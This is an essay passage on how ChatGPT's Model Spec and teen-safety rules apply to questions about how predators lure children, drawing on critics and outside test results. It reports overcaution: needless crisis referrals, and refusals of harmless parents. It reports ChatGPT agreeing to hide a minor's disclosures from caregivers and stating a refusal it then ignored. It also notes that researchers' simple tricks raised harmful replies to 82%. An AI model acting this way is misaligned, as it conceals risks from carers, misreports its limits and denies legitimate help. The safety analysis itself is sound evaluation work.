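The assistant needs to take care in choosing which trusted adult to suggest. OpenAI wants it to encourage involving parents and guardians when there is a credible risk, but the person who worries her may be her stepfather, and the assistant can't know this from one question. It could suggest a parent, another relative or a school counsellor, and add a child-protection helpline in case none of them feels safe. ChatGPT can also notify parents with linked accounts in limited high-risk situations. If a conversation about abuse at home triggered a notification, it could reach the abuser, so OpenAI would need to handle those cases very carefully.

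The assistant may also ask whether something happened that prompted her question, since it would be asking to support her, not to decide whether to refuse. She should be free not to answer, because plenty of 14-year-olds ask about this after a lesson at school.

Her next message could change the response. If she asks how to hide her chats with a 30-year-old from her parents, the assistant should decline to help her hide them, since OpenAI tells it not to take part in efforts to conceal harm. But it should not just refuse, because that might end the only conversation in which she was willing to mention something this worrying. It could also explain why the secrecy is a warning sign and help her work out how to tell someone.

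A 14-year-old could also ask because he wants to harm a younger child. The ordinary limits on detail apply to him too, and the answer for teenagers would give him no more than an adult gets.

All this assumes that the system recognises the user as a teenager and that she is using ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote the principles for ChatGPT, so a 14-year-old who uses another company's app may get the answer meant for adults.

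### The October 2026 version

OpenAI published another version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The luring question is one of these situations. The new text groups the rules under five values: fidelity to what people intend, minimizing harm, honesty, support for human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it also drops most of the rules on style and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

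The values don't all favour the same answer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which favours telling a parent how grooming works. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. It is foreseeable that a few abusers will read the answer, but just as foreseeable that some parents will miss the signs if nobody explains them, so this value doesn't clearly favour a refusal.

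The underlying framework seems to have changed less than the headings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version and found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. He also noticed that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on physical harm, and more on privacy and legality, in explaining the purpose of root-level rules. That shouldn't matter here, because child abuse is illegal as well as harmful. His comparison doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept the shopkeeper example or the exact limit on detail. OpenAI had described safe completion as a refusal style, so the cuts to the style rules could have affected that guidance too.

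The new section on context could make more difference to an adult. It explains how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants. If a mother has mentioned a nine-year-old who plays football, GPT could include advice about coaches without being asked. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should not overgeneralise from such information or reveal anything private. Privacy matters when a family shares one account, because if the mother had earlier confided suspicions about her partner, a reply that mentioned them could alert him.

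Many people who ask will have no history for GPT to use. Mowshowitz reports that GPT should, where possible, cover the different things an ambiguous request might mean. For the luring question, GPT could simply add a sentence to the parent's answer for a young reader who recognises the behaviour from her own life. The sentence would take the parent a few seconds to read, and it would reach a teenager whom the system had taken for an adult.

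## How readers judged the approach and what tests of models show

Nobody seems to have published a comment on the luring question itself, which is unsurprising if OpenAI never printed it as an example. The most detailed comments on the rules that would apply to an answer are in Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the May 2024 and February 2025 versions of the Model Spec. He mostly wants fewer refusals, while the child-safety groups that have tested ChatGPT want stronger protection for young users.

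### Where Mowshowitz would put the limit

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI using a rule about obeying the law to justify refusing to give shoplifting tips. He pointed out that in the United States, explaining in general terms how to commit a crime is usually protected speech, unless it directs or incites someone to commit one. He didn't mind the refusal, but he thought OpenAI should admit that such tips break a norm and make the company look bad.

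Answering questions about grooming could embarrass OpenAI more than answering questions about shoplifting. A screenshot of ChatGPT listing ways to lure children would look terrible, even if a mother had asked for the list and a charity prints the same one. Mowshowitz suggested an explicit rule against saying things that would reflect badly on OpenAI when quoted, though he would rather not need one. Such a rule would be more honest than blaming the law for a refusal, but it would be a poor guide here, because how bad a screenshot looks has little to do with whether the answer makes children safer.

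He also rewrote the rule on crime to forbid replies whose "primary impact" is to promote or facilitate illegal activity. The model should still keep other replies from being very useful to criminals, and balance that against other aims. For the luring question, this leads to roughly OpenAI's result, an answer without the parts that would help an abuser most. But if "primary" refers to what most askers do with the answer, the ban would allow almost any answer, since most askers are harmless. The requirement to limit usefulness to criminals would then be nearly the only restriction.

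Mowshowitz was unsure whether the first rule on information hazards should cover harms of this kind. Besides catastrophes and self-harm, he wondered about a third category, "Enabling harm at all?" OpenAI later widened the rule to cover them.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz argued that the new rule used the wrong test. OpenAI's test was whether a reply contained detailed, actionable steps. He proposed a "but for" test, based on whether the information would substantially enable the harm, or make it easier, compared with a world in which every AI refused to provide it. The two tests can give different answers about grooming. The verdicts below are inferences, since neither OpenAI nor Mowshowitz discusses these cases.

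| Part of an answer | OpenAI's test | The "but for" test |
|---|---|---|
| The stages of grooming, as a charity lists them for parents | Probably allowed, though a numbered list can look like instructions | Allowed, because a web search finds the same list |
| One sentence on how to win over a particular family | Forbidden, if it counts as a strategic insight | Forbidden, because no leaflet contains it |
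| Abusers' own wording for keeping a child quiet, from published research | Forbidden | Unclear, since it depends on how hard the wording is to find |

The "but for" test comes closer to measuring what matters, which is how much an answer adds to someone's ability to do harm. Its baseline also sensibly excludes answers from other companies' models, since otherwise every company could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But a model can check a draft for step-by-step instructions much more easily than it can estimate what a user would have found without its help.

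Discussing OpenAI's privacy rule, Mowshowitz argued that the fact that information is already online isn't a complete defence for providing it, because "making the ask too easy can change the situation in kind." He would be more relaxed about narrow requests than about requests for information in bulk, because a narrow request takes the asker more effort. That reasoning makes sense for phone numbers but not for grooming, where a question about how to approach one particular nine-year-old is the most worrying kind.

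### Examples that are too easy

Mowshowitz's biggest general complaint about the examples was that they often come from what he called the "most convenient world", where several reasons all support the same answer. He wanted inconvenient examples that show where the line is.

The shopkeeper example fits this complaint well. A model can learn from it that shopkeepers deserve an answer, but not what to do when the harm is grave and the user gives no reason for asking. The luring question would have been a much more awkward example for OpenAI to use, but printing it with a full compliant reply and a second reply marked as too detailed would remove much of the guesswork about "strategic insights." OpenAI may not want a sample answer about luring children on its website because of how it would look in a screenshot.

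Readers have also questioned whether the public text is complete. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the published version is allowed to omit details of the real one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review relayed an OpenAI researcher's assurance that the public text is the full final version and that the missing details are adjustments made during training. Someone replied asking OpenAI to commit to this officially. If OpenAI had unpublished guidance on grooming, a parent whose question was refused couldn't tell from the Model Spec whether the refusal was policy or a mistake.

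### Refusing people who sound suspicious

Mowshowitz disliked that the rule on illicit behaviour may lead the assistant to refuse a request it would have granted in more innocent words. In his view, users learn from this to "look less suspicious" and try again. He compared it to training an AI in a way that teaches it to deceive. He also conceded that suspicious wording can only add a reason to refuse, and he liked how clean the example of the bomb's volume was.

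The complaint has little force for a man who has said he wants to abuse a child, but more for honest people who word their questions badly. A grandmother who has just watched the news might type "how to lure kids", which reads like a plan. If the model refuses, she should reword the question, which isn't deceptive, but she needs some idea of what went wrong to do so.

Under the first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI trained its models to refuse by saying "can't" with minimal detail, so a user might not have been told why. OpenAI wrote that it was "not thrilled" with this approach. It thought an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule, but had found that doing so could sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. Mowshowitz found the lack of detail infuriating and would have accepted a short reference to a code of conduct.

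OpenAI's worry seems justified for the luring question, because telling the grandmother that the model can't assist with child abuse would sound like an accusation. The later style, safe completion, avoids most of this problem, since a reply that goes straight to warning signs shows her what help she can get without naming a suspected crime.

Mowshowitz also noticed that in the example about making a competitor look bad, the compliant reply answers a different request from the one the user made. A model could easily do the same with grooming, answering a mother's question with advice on passwords, curfews and open communication and never mentioning what abusers do. Such a reply isn't a refusal and might even look careful, but it wouldn't answer her question.

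### "No topic is off limits"

The guideline against avoiding a subject merely because it is sensitive or controversial also bears on her question. Its title, "No topic is off limits", is broader than the rule itself. As Mowshowitz notes in his list, the guideline applies only outside the "Stay in Bounds" rules, which include the bans on information hazards and on sexual content involving minors. As a guideline, it is also among the easiest rules to override. It therefore allows discussion of grooming but does not change the limit on detail.

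The title could still worry people who protect children. OpenAI introduced the Under-18 Principles after several teenagers had allegedly died by suicide following long conversations with chatbots, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI adds new teen safety rules to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's list of areas that call for extra care with teenagers includes graphic content and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, and a conversation about grooming could easily involve both. In principle, the order of authority resolves this. But a model has to learn to be open about a topic and careful with it in the same reply, and training could easily overdo one or the other.

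Futurism, a technology news site, commented on a different sweeping line, OpenAI's statement that only sexual content involving minors counts as "prohibited". Futurism took this to suggest that developers of sexual apps would have wide latitude. Mowshowitz had applauded the same policy because he wanted fewer limits on erotica, swearing and violence. Neither was discussing advice on crime, which other rules restrict even when it contains nothing sexual.

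### Promises and measurements

Other critics care more about whether ChatGPT follows the rules than about how they are worded. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that "intentions are ultimately just words" unless measured behaviour and enforcement back them up. Knutsson (2025), in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, reports that lawmakers, educators and child-safety advocates also want proof.

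OpenAI would probably agree with much of this. It calls the Model Spec descriptive in many ways but also "a target for where we want model behavior to go", which it can train towards and evaluate against. That use is reasonable, but it makes the Spec less useful as a promise, because when ChatGPT wrongly refuses a mother, OpenAI can answer that the model hasn't reached the target yet.

OpenAI's own evaluation provides little evidence about any single question, because its 596 test conversations average between two and three per focus area. Even if one of them concerned grooming, a pass would show only that the model responded acceptably to that wording.

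When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky responded with *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families. They thought separate experiences for minors were the right direction, but they wanted tests of how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, and how often its systems fail to alert parents. They wrote that unreliable alerts may give parents a false sense of safety.

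### What testers found with teenage accounts

For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers and ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The testers ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

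| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts and harder to dismiss as chance. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. It didn't calculate how much its raters agreed.

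The last row is the most encouraging for a 14-year-old who asks about predators. Some tests also resembled her question in that testers described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother. In these tests, ChatGPT reliably named a trusted adult and often listed options. The report gives no percentage for these responses, but they are what the Under-18 Principles would lead one to expect.

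Other results are less reassuring for a frightened girl who asks about predators. On a matched set of prompts, replies became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to roughly tenth grade. She needs to understand "it isn't your fault" the first time she reads it. Virtually all replies to the crisis prompts contained a follow-up question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. If ChatGPT treats questions about predators the same way, it will seldom ask whether something happened to her.

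In one conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell nobody. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory but still recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media considers this a breach of OpenAI's rule against helping minors hide symptoms or communications from a trusted caregiver. A child told by an abuser to keep quiet might make the same request, and ChatGPT would help conceal the abuse if it agreed.

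Testers also found replies in which the model stated a limit and then ignored it. When they asked ChatGPT to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it declined in one sentence and began the scene in the next. OpenAI rejects a similar pattern in its bomb example. But ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in the same tests, before and after the launch.

The age system did poorly in a seven-day test. Testers ran about 1,000 prompts on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and sometimes saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen version. A 13-year-old who signs up as an adult could therefore ask about predators and get the answer meant for parents.

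### Alerts that parents may never see

Common Sense Media tested the alerts separately, on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Testers talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent received an alert. The full set of tests ran for weeks and produced four alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) highlights the two that came after the launch and reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay explains only part of the result.

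The figure of two in 450 makes the system look worse than it was. The psychiatrists judged that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, and nobody would want 251 emails about one child. Still, a first disclosure on a new account should trigger an email.

OpenAI says its alerts to parents cover suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders, but it doesn't list grooming. A mother who has linked her account to her daughter's might not be alerted if the girl tells ChatGPT that a coach keeps messaging her at night. The controls also don't let parents read a teenager's chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. The article also describes a November 2025 test of OpenAI's earlier controls, in which the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teen account and found exposure to risky content and delays before the controls took effect.

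A parent who wants to protect a child from grooming can't rely on the alerts alone, which makes an answer to her question about how predators lure children more valuable.

### How much failure to accept

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Harm judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated child users harmful, and 82% when its researchers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. The responses included ways to self-harm and a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

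The 41% comes from researchers' tests of safeguards around dangerous subjects, so it doesn't measure the share of all children's conversations that go wrong. The doubling is more informative because it suggests that some users can get what ChatGPT first withheld by rephrasing their request. That supports keeping the limit on detail the same for everyone.

The group also said, "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." This is an understandable standard for instructions on self-harm, since a child loses nothing if ChatGPT never provides them. It doesn't work well for questions about how predators lure children, because a model would have to refuse everyone, including parents, to be sure of never helping an abuser. Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT would similarly deny an answer to a 14-year-old who would rather type the question than ask an adult, though she might get a better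 answer from a helpline.

### A test with parents in it

In all of these outside tests, the testers posed as children or teenagers, never as a mother asking how predators operate. Common Sense Media includes grooming among its most severe harms, but the category concerns facilitating it. KORA, a child safety benchmark, defines grooming as behaviour that builds inappropriate trust, seeks secrecy or escalates intimacy. A model can score perfectly on such measures by never behaving like a groomer or helping one, and still refuse to explain grooming to a parent.

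The tests include one small measure of excessive caution. The psychiatrists decided that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one in response to 27. Common Sense Media doesn't count a needless referral as a failure in itself, but worries that teenagers will stop reading referrals if they appear everywhere. A helpline number at the end of an answer to a mother would do her no harm. But the result shows that ChatGPT can react to a subject as though it were an emergency, and the same habit could lead it to refuse questions about child abuse.

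We don't know how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses harmless askers, and a few prompts wouldn't be enough to find out. If it wrongly refused one parent in 50, a test with three prompts would have only a 6% chance of catching a refusal. With 100 differently worded prompts, the chance would be about 87%. Even if ChatGPT refused none of the 100, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, or roughly 300,000 of 9.99 million harmless askers.

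Counting refusals would miss replies that offer only advice about passwords and curfews. Graders would need to check whether each answer describes what abusers do, whether it gives the parent something to notice or do, and whether it includes anything that mainly helps an abuser. The prompts should include clumsily worded ones like the grandmother's, and some from users who state a plan to abuse a child, since a model that answers everybody would otherwise get a perfect score for helpfulness. Testers should also ask follow-up questions, because a model that handles the first question well may give away too much by the fourth.
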